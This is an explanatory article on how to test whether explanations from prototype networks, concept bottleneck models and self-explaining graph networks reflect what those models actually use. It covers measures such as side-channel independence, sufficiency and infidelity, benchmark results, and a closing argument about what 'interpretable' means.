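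The training penalty doesn't have this weakness, because it compares probabilities. One measure Debot and Marra suggest for it is total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference between the two probabilities. This distance is 0.48 for the lesion and 0.02 for the borderline case. Reporting its average alongside SIS would show how much of the model's confidence comes from the side channel.

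Rare classes can also hide a model's dependence on its side channel. Suppose 5% of the scans in a test set show a disease. A model may detect every diseased scan through its side channel, but predict "healthy" for all scans when the side channel is fixed. The two modes agree on 95% of the scans, even though every diagnosis of disease depends on the side channel. Measured separately, agreement would be 100% for healthy scans and 0% for diseased ones. Debot and Marra used modified versions of accuracy and SIS for MNIST-Addition, partly because of such imbalance.

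Measures of how much information the concepts contain can miss this dependence too. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which estimates the share of the available information about the class that the concepts supply:

I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

Debot and Marra object that a model can score 100% while ignoring its concepts. If the concepts fully determine the class, the side channel can contain the same information in unreadable form. The final layer can then use only the side channel, so the concepts play no part in producing a prediction they could have explained.

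Debot and Marra reject separating the side channel from the concepts as a general solution. Removing concept information from the side channel stops it from duplicating the concepts, but the channel can still carry other information about the class. A model can also be independent of a side channel that duplicates the concepts, if the task predictor ignores that channel.

### Corrections that leave the side channel unchanged

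Users can also test how much a model depends on its concepts by correcting them, but a model that responds well to corrections may still rely heavily on the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this response depends on the task predictor as well as on the information in the concept scores. A hybrid model can keep the named and unnamed information separate and still combine the two badly after a correction.

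In an extreme case, the side channel could record when the concept predictor is wrong. Suppose a species is positive whenever it has black wings, the concept predictor is right for 90% of the birds, and the side channel marks the other 10%. The task predictor can learn to reverse the concept for marked birds, which makes it 100% accurate. If a user then corrects the concepts but leaves the marks, the model reverses the corrected values too, and accuracy falls to 90%. Verghese and colleagues' proof that corrections can do harm relies on a similar effect, in which a correction moves errors to other cases instead of removing them.

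Marcou and colleagues therefore update the side channel whenever a user corrects a concept. Their model represents the concepts and 20 unnamed variables as a joint normal distribution, which includes how strongly each pair varies together. For one concept and one unnamed variable, the update is

new mean = old mean + (covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected concept score − predicted concept score).

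Suppose a user confirms black wings, which raises the concept's score by 4, from −1 to 3 on the log-odds scale. If the concept has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the unnamed variable, that variable's mean rises by (2/4) × 4 = 2. If the two are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the correction doesn't change the unnamed variable. Training also includes a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty for wrong predictions after a full correction. In this version, the penalty is applied after the model has updated its side channel.

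They tested the method on birds, with all 112 concepts and with only 22, and on 50 classes of animals, with 85 concepts and with only 9. They report that with the incomplete lists, it predicted the class better than competing concept models and still responded well to corrections.

The update makes corrections more consistent but leaves the side channel no more readable. When a user corrects the wings and the predicted species changes, part of the change may come from unnamed variables that moved at the same time. Marcou and colleagues measure class and concept accuracy, and how class accuracy changes as users correct more concepts. Those results can show that corrections help, but separating the effect of the wings from that of the unnamed variables would require repeating the correction with the side channel held fixed.

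## Testing whether an explanation reflects what the network uses

The side-channel score tests a single component. More general tests change the image, the network or the training data and check whether the outcome fits the explanation. Researchers sometimes exempt prototype classifiers from some of these tests. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoScore, a benchmark for prototype networks that omits completeness, the degree to which an explanation captures the whole decision process. Monke and colleagues hold that these networks are complete by design because the explanation is equivalent to the model. But ProtoPNet's table of scores leaves out the encoder, so someone still has to check that the displayed patches are what the encoder responded to.

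### Three measures of faithfulness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020 for text classifiers, both start with a part R of the input that the explanation picks out. If s is the score of the predicted class and x is the input, then

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R).

Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because this means the score falls little when only R is kept. Comprehensiveness is better when it is high, because this means the score falls a lot when R is removed.

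Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is for explanations that give every feature a number. If φ is the list of numbers and I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input,

infidelity = average over many changes I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

The product φ·I is the drop in score that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. If an explanation gives a branch 1.5 points and removing the branch lowers the score by 1.0, that removal adds (1.5 − 1.0)² = 0.25 to the average. Lower infidelity is better.

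These measures can disagree even about a very simple classifier. Suppose that

score = max(head, wing) × (0.5 + 0.5 × background),

where each input is 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if the tester has removed it. Either the head or the wing is enough to recognise the bird, and a familiar background doubles the score. With all three present, the score is 1.

| Explanation | Score with only this part | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this part | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
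|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency ranks "head" first because the head can produce a score by itself. Comprehensiveness ranks "background" first because nothing replaces the background when it is removed, even though it can't produce any score by itself. When the head is removed, the wing replaces it.

Longer explanations tend to do better on both measures. "Head and wing" together score 0.5 on sufficiency and 1 on comprehensiveness. The whole picture gets the best possible scores, 0 on sufficiency and 1 on comprehensiveness, even though it explains nothing. Testers therefore have to compare explanations of the same size.

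An explanation's infidelity depends on which removals the tester includes, so infidelity alone can't show which explanation is more faithful. For example, one explanation might give the head 1 and everything else 0, while another gives the background 1 and everything else 0. If the tester removes one part at a time, the head explanation has an infidelity of 0.42 and the background explanation 0.08. If the tester always removes the head and the wing together, the head explanation scores a perfect 0 and the background explanation scores 1. If the tester uses all four removals equally often, both score 0.31.

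### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts come from choices that anyone designing a faithfulness test has to make: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They restate eight published measures, including the five below, in terms of these choices.

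| Measure | Changed inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only R remains | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | R is missing | The score falls | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | The highest-ranked regions disappear step by step | The score falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Many different changes | The drop matches the explanation's prediction | Average |
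| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features are missing, all the same size | Larger drops go with larger numbers in the explanation | Correlation |

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran a test similar to the one in the third row. They deleted the highest-ranked pixels in small steps, but measured the similarity to a prototype instead of the class score.

Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. In their example, an input has four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. When only two features remain, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Each of three competing explanations gives every feature a number, and R is the set of two features with the highest numbers.

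| Explanation | R | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The numbers in the top row equal the four single-feature drops, so that explanation's infidelity is 0. Its two highest features score only 1 point by themselves, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. The other two features score 6 points without them, so its comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. The explanation that is best on infidelity is therefore worst on both other measures, and those two measures rank the remaining two explanations differently.

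The model in the proof isn't unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score. But the proof shows only that reversals can happen, not how often they happen with real classifiers.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, all the measures check whether an explanation is accurate, but highlighting a head can mean either that the prediction depends on the head or that the head is enough to produce it. The measures therefore don't rest on rival ideas of faithfulness, and they aren't just noisy estimates of the same quantity. People have to decide which meaning the explanation has based on what they use it for. As a case study, they apply this to the reasons lenders give for refusing credit.

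A ProtoPNet display combines several meanings, and each needs a different test. The points in the table predict how much the score would fall without each prototype, so infidelity is the natural measure. The box around the head implies that the match depends on the pixels inside it, which can be tested by removing those pixels and measuring how much the match weakens. If a birdwatcher takes the display to mean that these patches are enough to identify the species, the test should measure sufficiency.

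### Randomising the weights or the labels

Other researchers test an explanation by changing the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time starting at the output, and redrew the saliency map after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. If a map stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't be showing what the network learned.

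"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested explanation methods by randomizing the layers of networks trained on ImageNet photographs, pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network learned. Plain gradient maps show how strongly the score reacts to small changes in each pixel, while GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. But the maps from Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative gradients, and from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without any training. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph can therefore look like a sensible explanation even if it doesn't reflect how the network classified the photograph.

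For two other methods, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the bird's shape remained visible even in maps from largely random networks. These maps scored as similar to the originals when the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's contribution, but when they included signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

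In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks performed no better than chance on new images. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed. The Guided BackProp map of a digit also changed, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the memorised label.

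One objection to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* is that its results depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided BackProp passed this version, so it may have failed the earlier one partly because it was tested on pictures in which the outline of the only object was also the right answer.

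Passing the weight randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. It shows only that the explanation map depends on the network's weights, and a map that highlighted all the wrong regions could depend on them too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a classifier that produces its own maps, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

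ProtoPNet should pass the weight test easily, because its similarity map comes directly from the encoder's vectors, and a random encoder would place almost every patch at a different distance from the stored prototypes. Shuffling the labels would probably reveal more. A tester could show people patches from an ordinary ProtoPNet and from one that had memorised random labels. If people found both sets equally convincing, convincing patches would be no evidence that the network had learned anything sensible about birds.

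### Removing features and retraining

ROAR ("remove and retrain") is a benchmark that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image, then removes the highest-ranked ones from both the training and the test images. The tester then trains a new network on the altered images, so missing pixels are no longer unusual for it. If the method ranks pixels well, this network should be less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels removed.

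ROAR removes features and retrains the network, so it tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their framework for this reason. Suppose the head and the wing each identify a bird species perfectly, and the original network uses only the head. A network retrained on headless birds will learn to use the wing and be just as accurate. The head would then seem unimportant, although the original network relied on it entirely. The remaining prototypes in Gautam and colleagues' traffic-sign network took over in a similar way.

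A large loss of accuracy is more informative because it suggests that the removed pixels contained information about the class that the rest of the image can't replace. But the loss can understate how much information was removed if the shape of the gaps reveals the class. For example, if an explanation method always marks the long bill of one species, removing those pixels leaves a long, thin gap that the new network can learn to recognise.

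### Removing parts from synthetic birds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered their own bird images for *FunnyBirds*, which let them remove parts without retraining the network or leaving gaps in the image. Each bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. They designed 26 versions of these parts in total, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 combinations at random as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. They also removed up to five parts at random from half of the training images, so the network is trained on birds with missing parts as well as complete ones.

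For any test image, the software can render the same scene without one of the parts. The drop in the class score then shows how much the network relies on that part. To score an explanation, Hesse and colleagues compare the order of these drops with the order of importance in the explanation:

single deletion = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation between the two orders).

The result is 1 if the orders always match, 0 if they are always reversed, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The preservation and deletion checks resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness but record only whether the predicted class changes.

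Hesse and colleagues reported a single-deletion score of 0.24 for ProtoPNet, the lowest of any method for which they could compute one. This score corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, so the explanations tended to put the parts in the wrong order. The researchers suggested that this was due to ProtoPNet's poor localisation and to similarities that make no sense to people.

Much of the problem was an error in the published code, which Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) describe in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*. Correcting it raised the score to 0.75. They also object to the original benchmark's use of boxes. The benchmark filled each prototype's box with its highest similarity, even when the box covered most of the bird. They instead multiplied each prototype's similarity map by its weight and added up the maps.

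| Test | Published | Corrected, with boxes | Corrected, with similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The corrected score of 0.83 is higher than the 0.79 of the best other method in the original comparison, although Hesse and colleagues warn against directly comparing different types of explanation. Boxes do better on the preservation and deletion checks because they include too many parts. If a box covers the whole bird, keeping the "important" parts means keeping everything. Both versions do poorly on distractibility, which measures whether an explanation leaves out parts that don't matter.

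ProtoPNet also scores low on target sensitivity. This test takes one bird and two species that each share two parts with it, then checks whether the explanation for each species highlights the parts that species shares with the bird. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the low score suggests that ProtoPNet's boxes hardly distinguish the evidence for one species from the evidence for another.

The good single-deletion score may not hold for other encoders. Before the correction, Opłatek and colleagues wrote their own version of the experiment and trained their own networks. In those runs, the similarity maps scored 0.73 with a ResNet-50 encoder, but 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet169, both no better than chance.

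Hesse and colleagues also checked 1,000 of the patches that ProtoPNet matched in test images. Only 510 touched the same type of body part as the prototype they were matched to. Another 26.3% of the patches touched no body part, and 18.5% covered four or five. So a ProtoPNet's explanation can rank the importance of a bird's parts fairly well overall even though about half of its individual comparisons fail to match the same type of part.

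One limit of synthetic birds is that their backgrounds contain no information about the species, so a network can't learn to rely on a branch as it might with real photographs. Deleting one part at a time also ignores how parts interact. If a network computes max(head, wing), removing either part changes nothing, so the test would count both as unimportant even on perfectly rendered images.

### Images unlike the training data

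Nobody can remove the beak from a real photograph so cleanly. Testers usually paint the pixels grey, blur them or fill them with noise, and the network's training data may have included nothing similar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that the change in output then reflects how the model handles unfamiliar input rather than what the missing feature did.

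Prototype networks have a particular weakness here, because the filling can match a prototype. In the worked example, species A beat species B by 5.5 points to 3.5, and the branch supplied 1.5 of A's points. Suppose a tester paints the branch grey, and B's grey wing prototype matches the paint, which raises its similarity from 2.0 to 2.5. A falls to 4.0 and B rises to 4.0, so A loses its 2.0-point lead. The tester attributes the whole loss to the branch, though 0.5 points of it came from the paint.

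Using several fillings helps to detect this, because a grey wing won't match both grey paint and noise. Including such changes in training is more reliable. Sacha and colleagues' masking of training images also makes masked test images less unusual. But a developer has to do this before training ends. If an outside tester retrains the network, the results describe a different network, as with ROAR.

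### Selections that give away the answer

Some classifiers first select part of the input and then predict the class from that part alone. The prediction for an input x is f(q(x)), where q is the selector and f is the classifier. The selected part may not be the reason for the prediction, even though f receives nothing else, because q has access to the whole input and training rewards any selection that helps f find the right class.

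The selector can therefore classify the image itself and encode the answer in its choice of patch. It could select a patch of sky from the top left corner for every sparrow and one from the bottom right corner for every wren. The classifier would only have to learn which corner means which bird. The user would see a patch of sky as the explanation, and it would pass the sufficiency test because f gives the same score when it receives only that patch.

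Whether a test catches this depends on which parts of the model the tester runs again:

- If the tester sends the selected patch straight to f, the score stays the same and the explanation passes.
- If the tester blanks out the rest of the photograph and runs the selector again too, the selector no longer has a bird to recognise, so it can't reliably choose the right corner.
- If the tester removes the patch and runs the whole model again, the selector can choose another patch in the same corner. Comprehensiveness is then close to zero, which shows that the patch was not needed.
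- If the tester replaces the patch's content with something from another photograph and sends it to f, an unchanged prediction shows that only the position matters.

ProtoPNet has no separate selector, but its encoder can cause a similar problem. The vector for the grid cell covering the head may also contain information about the branch, so a tester who keeps only that vector also keeps this information. The test is only meaningful if the tester blanks out pixels and reruns the encoder, as Djoumessi and colleagues did when they masked everything in an eye scan except the best-matching patches.

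### Self-explaining graph networks

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from classifiers for graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A self-explaining graph network uses the same layout, f(q(G)), where q extracts a smaller graph from the full graph G to serve as the explanation.

In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analyse an idealised network that makes no mistakes and either keeps or drops each edge completely. They prove that the usual training objective for such a network is lowest when q extracts the smallest subgraph that gets the right label. They call this subgraph a trivial explanation.

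Suppose a classifier f answers "yes" if every node in a graph has at least one edge. For a graph of three nodes where only the first two are connected, the right answer is "no", and a user would expect the explanation to be the third node. But any node looks isolated when shown by itself, so the first node is an equally good trivial explanation. This is a simple example of an extractor encoding the answer in its selection. The extractor has to select a single node, because f would answer "yes" if given the edge between the first two. That choice depends on the third node, which the explanation may leave out.

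Azzolin and colleagues also prove that two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations on every graph where their answers agree. Their example compares the rule above with the rule "there is at least one edge". When both rules give "yes", any single edge is a trivial explanation, and when both give "no", any single node is. Even all of these explanations together would not reveal which rule the network followed.

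Their theorem on faithfulness uses the second rule. They define

sufficiency = e^(−c), where c is the share of predictions that change when the tester alters everything outside the explanation,

necessity = 1 − e^(−d), where d is the share that change when the tester alters the explanation itself.

Here, higher is better for both. Faithfulness is their harmonic mean, 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity), which is zero if either is zero. (By this formula, necessity can't exceed 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, though Azzolin and colleagues give its maximum as 1.)

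A triangle has three edges, so it satisfies the rule "there is at least one edge". The trivial explanation is one of those edges. Altering the rest of the graph never changes the answer, so sufficiency is 1. Altering the chosen edge doesn't change the answer either, because the other two edges remain, so necessity is 0. The explanation therefore has zero faithfulness.

The explanation can be true despite its score of zero. "There is an edge here" is a good reason to conclude that the graph has an edge, and it scores zero only because either of two other edges would have supported the same conclusion. The head in max(head, wing) has the same problem. The theorem shows that training for small, sufficient explanations doesn't make them necessary, and that a measure that requires both sufficiency and necessity penalises any explanation that gives one of several equally good reasons.

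Trivial explanations work better for tasks that depend only on whether some pattern is present. Azzolin and colleagues prove that when the answer in such a task is "yes", the explanation guarantees that label no matter which other parts of the graph are added back. A single ProtoPNet similarity score also depends only on whether a pattern is present, because it records whether a matching patch appears anywhere in the picture. But the predicted species depends on other patches too, which can add points for a rival species.

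These proofs concern idealised networks, but earlier experiments had found problems in trained ones. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the networks' explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. PIGNN+P adapts ProtoPNet to graphs, PIGNN+T adapts TesNet, and ProtGNN is another prototype network. The columns show how often a prediction changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right.

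| Network and data | Accuracy | Only the explanation kept (lower is better) | Only a random subgraph kept | Explanation removed (higher is better) | Random subgraph removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, molecules (BBBP) | 86% | 7% | 20% | 33% | 22% |
| ProtGNN, molecules (MUTAG) | 82% | 10% | 18% | 34% | 20% |
| PIGNN+T, synthetic shapes | 98% | 21% | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| PIGNN+P, synthetic shapes | 100% | 59% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

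The bottom row shows the worst case, a ProtoPNet-style network that classified every graph correctly. But its explanations were less sufficient than random subgraphs, and removing them made almost no difference. On the BBBP molecules, the same design's explanations beat random subgraphs on both tests, so a good result on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

Part of the failure may come from the test. The 50% figures for random subgraphs did not vary between runs, which suggests that the network gave every damaged graph the same label, probably because of the damage itself.

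A third measure compares the predicted probabilities before and after removing everything outside the explanation. ProtGNN's explanations of the MUTAG molecules had a perfect score of 0.00 on this measure, but random subgraphs did too, so the score doesn't show that the explanations were faithful.

Christiansen and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the MUTAG collection has only 188 molecules. They suspect the explanations are faithful to the prototypes, but that this is no longer guaranteed once the network translates a prototype back into nodes and edges. ProtoPNet does the same kind of translation when it turns a vector into a box on a photograph.

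### Predicted effects and trained interventions

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, and they propose two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first is agreement. For every change that the explanation is meant to cover,

|actual change in score − change the explanation predicts| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The other condition is validity, which requires that training prepared the model for the kind of change the tester makes. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in hidden words, so a hidden word is ordinary input for it and a tester can hide words without leaving familiar territory. The paper promotes a company's own product, but its conditions apply to any model.

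Agreement is stricter than infidelity, which averages the squared errors. If an explanation predicts 99 changes exactly and misses the hundredth by 5 points, its infidelity is 25/100 = 0.25, which may look harmless. But with a tolerance of 1 point, the explanation fails on agreement because that one error is too large.

In ProtoPNet, deleting the branch prototype from the sum gives perfect agreement, but painting over the branch in the photograph may not, because it could also change the head's score. This second test also fails on validity, since ordinary ProtoPNet training includes no painted photographs. A developer who reports only the deletion test can claim perfect agreement without testing the encoder.

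An explanation can satisfy both conditions and still mislead. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation may correctly predict what happens when the concept's value changes, but its name describes only part of what the concept contains. The black-wings score that also encodes the species has the same fault. Madsen and colleagues therefore add three more conditions before they call a model inherently interpretable: the explained variables must be part of the calculation, people's descriptions of them must be accurate, and together they must account for at least a set share of the prediction.

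### A test procedure for a prototype classifier

No single test covers the whole path from the pixels to the class. The steps below start with the one that takes the least effort, and a failure at an early step can make a later one pointless.

1. Decide what the display is supposed to show, such as which patches the species score depends on. Then fix the test photographs, the changes to make, the measure and the pass mark. Include wrong predictions and rare species. This step can't refute anything, but it prevents testers from picking the most flattering measure afterwards.

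2. Add up the points from all prototypes for the predicted species and its closest rivals, and compare the totals with the points on display. If hidden prototypes decide the outcome, this refutes the claim that the display explains why the species won. The check can't detect any fault in the encoder.

3. Randomise the encoder's weights layer by layer and draw the patches again. If they stay in the same places, this refutes the claim that the picture depends on what the network learned, and the drawing method needs replacing before any further test of location. If they move, they may still be in the wrong places.

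4. Change only the pixels outside each box, as in the misalignment benchmark, and record how far the similarity drops. A large drop refutes the claim that the match depends only on the patch inside the box.

5. Remove the displayed patches from the photograph and run the whole network again, then do the same with only those patches left. Repeat both with random patches of the same size and with at least two kinds of filling. If the displayed patches do no better than random ones, this refutes the claim that the network needs them or that they are enough, depending on which of the two tests they fail. If the result changes with the filling, it is the test that has failed, and the explanation remains unproven.

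6. Where removing a patch had no effect, remove it together with other displayed patches. If the score now drops sharply, this refutes the conclusion that the patch doesn't matter. In the example with max(head, wing), removing either part costs nothing and removing both takes the score from 1 to 0.

7. Check what the prototypes mean. Altering one property of the photograph at a time, such as its colour, can refute a reader's guess about why two patches match. Replacing the prototypes with pictures of something else can refute the claim that the classifier's accuracy depends on what they show. If the classifier also has a side channel, its side-channel score can refute the claim that the readable parts determine the class.

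8. If a feature still seems suspicious, remove it from all the training photographs and train a new network. If the new network is just as accurate, this refutes the claim that the task requires the feature. Whether the original network used it is a matter for steps 5 and 6, because retraining produces a different network.

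## Does an unreadable component defeat the claim to interpretability?

Tests can show that an explanation is wrong about a patch, a weight or a concept. Whether a classifier with an unreadable component still counts as interpretable also depends on what the word means. The case against such a classifier is a short argument:

1. An interpretable model derives its predictions only from units that people understand.
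2. This model derives its predictions partly from a unit that people don't understand.
3. So this model is not interpretable.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a defender has to reject or weaken one of them.

### What the premises assume

Premise 1 is close to Debot and Marra's definition of representation interpretability, and it depends on what "derives" means. A class derives from the concept scores, which derive from the encoder's latent vectors, so the class also derives from the latent vectors. Debot and Marra avoid this consequence by starting at the concepts. They assume that concepts are interpretable units because training ties each one to human labels, and they don't ask how the encoder produced the scores.

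Premise 2 needs evidence about the particular model. A model can contain an unreadable unit without using it, for example if the final layer gives that unit a weight of zero. Whether the premise holds also depends on who the "people" are, since an ophthalmologist may recognise a prototype that means nothing to a patient. The premise can be true even of a model whose inputs all have names, because readers can misunderstand a named input. For example, they may take a leaking "black wings" score to be only about wings.

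### If the encoder counts, every deep classifier fails

If premise 1 applies all the way back to the pixels, it excludes every classifier that begins with a deep encoder. Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest would meet this standard, but ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and concept bottleneck models would fail it along with ordinary networks, so it could not help anyone choose among them.

The strict reply is that a standard for interpretability can be right even if no image classifier meets it. Baniecki and Biecek come close to this view. They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", and find it hard to name any deep architecture that is interpretable by design. They regard prototypes as useful for visualising a trained network, much like post-hoc methods for ordinary networks, but think they offer no better guarantee that the model is correct. They also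 think the label "interpretable" can create a false sense of security.

But the encoder can't be their only reason, because they also say that concept bottleneck models look more interpretable than prototype networks, and both have encoders. The advantages they see in concept models come later in the calculation. A fixed list of concepts leaves less room for shortcuts, or at least gives the shortcuts names, and developers can control how many concepts each class uses. The point about names is too optimistic, because a shortcut hidden in the "black wings" score is labelled with the wrong name.

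### Lipton's senses of interpretability

The lenient reply is that designers only ever claimed that the steps after the encoder are readable. Whether that claim holds depends on the kind of readability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" covers several ideas and that anyone who claims it should say which one they mean. He distinguishes transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which is useful information about a model that need not reveal how it works. Transparency has three senses:

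- Simulatability: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation for a prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the training procedure behaves and can prove, for example, that it will reach a unique solution.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three senses and still calls interpretability ill-defined.

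A deep encoder has none of the three. The steps after it can do better, but don't always. ProtoPNet's bird model multiplies 2,000 similarities by their weights for each of 200 species. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person working without a break would need about 46 days. If every weight between a prototype and another species were exactly zero, the work would still take five and a half hours. In QPM, comparing two species takes at most ten numbers. Lipton likewise argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a small neural network.

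Algorithmic transparency is also limited. Refitting ProtoPNet's final layer is a convex problem, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. But the encoder and the prototypes are first trained by ordinary gradient descent, which has no such guarantee.

The lenient reply treats the similarities or concept scores as the inputs to a small, readable model, so it depends mostly on decomposability. Decomposability requires each input to be interpretable by itself, and Lipton points out that this rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. He is discussing linear models, which often need such features to match a neural network's accuracy. If we set the encoder aside, ProtoPNet is a linear model of this kind, with features engineered by a deep network.

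ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ends in a linear layer that combines 2,048 numbers, so its arithmetic after the encoder is as readable as ProtoPNet's. If readable arithmetic were enough, nearly every image classifier would be interpretable. ProtoPNet adds a picture for each number, and a concept bottleneck model adds a name. The lenient reply therefore depends on how well the pictures and names describe the numbers. This is a serious problem for ProtoPNet, since most of its bird prototypes failed the consistency test, and a related network did almost as well with pictures of cars.

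The lenient reply therefore applies to an unreadable encoder, but not to a meaningless prototype, a leaking score or a side channel. Even the encoder needs some independent check. A nurse can rely on a thermometer without understanding its electronics because someone has compared its readings with known temperatures. Testers can similarly check a concept score against labelled images, at least for the kinds of image they have labelled. A prototype has no label, so they can only ask people whether the matched patches look alike.

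Lipton also accepts that people explain their decisions without being transparent, but he classes their explanations as post-hoc, because people may decide by one process and explain by another. This weakens a popular defence of prototype networks, that people who recognise a sparrow can't describe how their visual cortex works either. A classifier that is interpretable only in the way people are would offer the kind of explanation that self-explaining classifiers were meant to replace. Lipton's examples of post-hoc explanation include calling a tumour malignant because it looks like other tumours. ProtoPNet differs because its comparisons produce the score, but those comparisons are between vectors rather than the pictures that the user compares.

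### Interpretability by degrees

A defender can also treat interpretability as a matter of degree. Premise 1 then becomes the claim that a model is less interpretable the more its predictions depend on units people don't understand, and the conclusion weakens from "not interpretable" to "less interpretable". Debot and Marra take this view of side channels. They define interpretability as all-or-nothing for a single prediction, but a model can be partially interpretable, depending on how much it relies on its side channel, which they measure with a side-channel independence score.

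Such a measure can test premise 2, which is false for the images tested if holding the unreadable part constant never changes any class score. It can also compare two models on the same task and identify the individual predictions that depend on the unreadable part, so that the display can flag them.

A score can't determine how much dependence on an unreadable component is too much. Debot and Marra leave the user to decide whether the model is interpretable enough to trust. A score of 95% might satisfy a birdwatcher but not a radiologist, who would want to know which scans make up the other 5%.

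Measuring how much an unreadable component contributes to a prediction helps with side channels and individual prototypes, but it doesn't resolve the objection about encoders. The final layer receives concepts and a side channel as separate inputs, so a tester can hold one constant and see what the other does. The encoder comes before both, and holding its output constant would give every image the same prediction. Its contribution is therefore total in every deep classifier, whether it compares the shapes of heads or responds to traces of JPEG compression.

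The measure also depends on the assumption that the concept scores are readable. The model with the leaking "black wings" score has no side channel, so it would score 100% for independence, even though the leak decides every prediction. A penalty on side channels could increase such leakage by pushing unnamed information into the concept scores. Debot and Marra guard against this by rounding the concept predictions and by not using the class error to adjust the concept predictor. A developer who skipped these precautions could use the penalty to improve the independence score without making the model any more readable.

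### A defence of leakage

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether unnamed information makes a model less interpretable at all. He argues that claims that it does are unfalsifiable until their proponents define interpretability. He does not claim that leakage is always harmless.

He also argues that some leakage is often necessary, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. Developers can't foresee every concept that a future task will need. If a list of animal traits omits scales, for example, a model restricted to that list may be unable to recognise reptiles. Even models that get their concepts automatically from foundation models tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

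His third argument is that partial explanations are useful. Experts often give partial reasons too, and a model without leakage can explain no more of the answer and gets more answers wrong.

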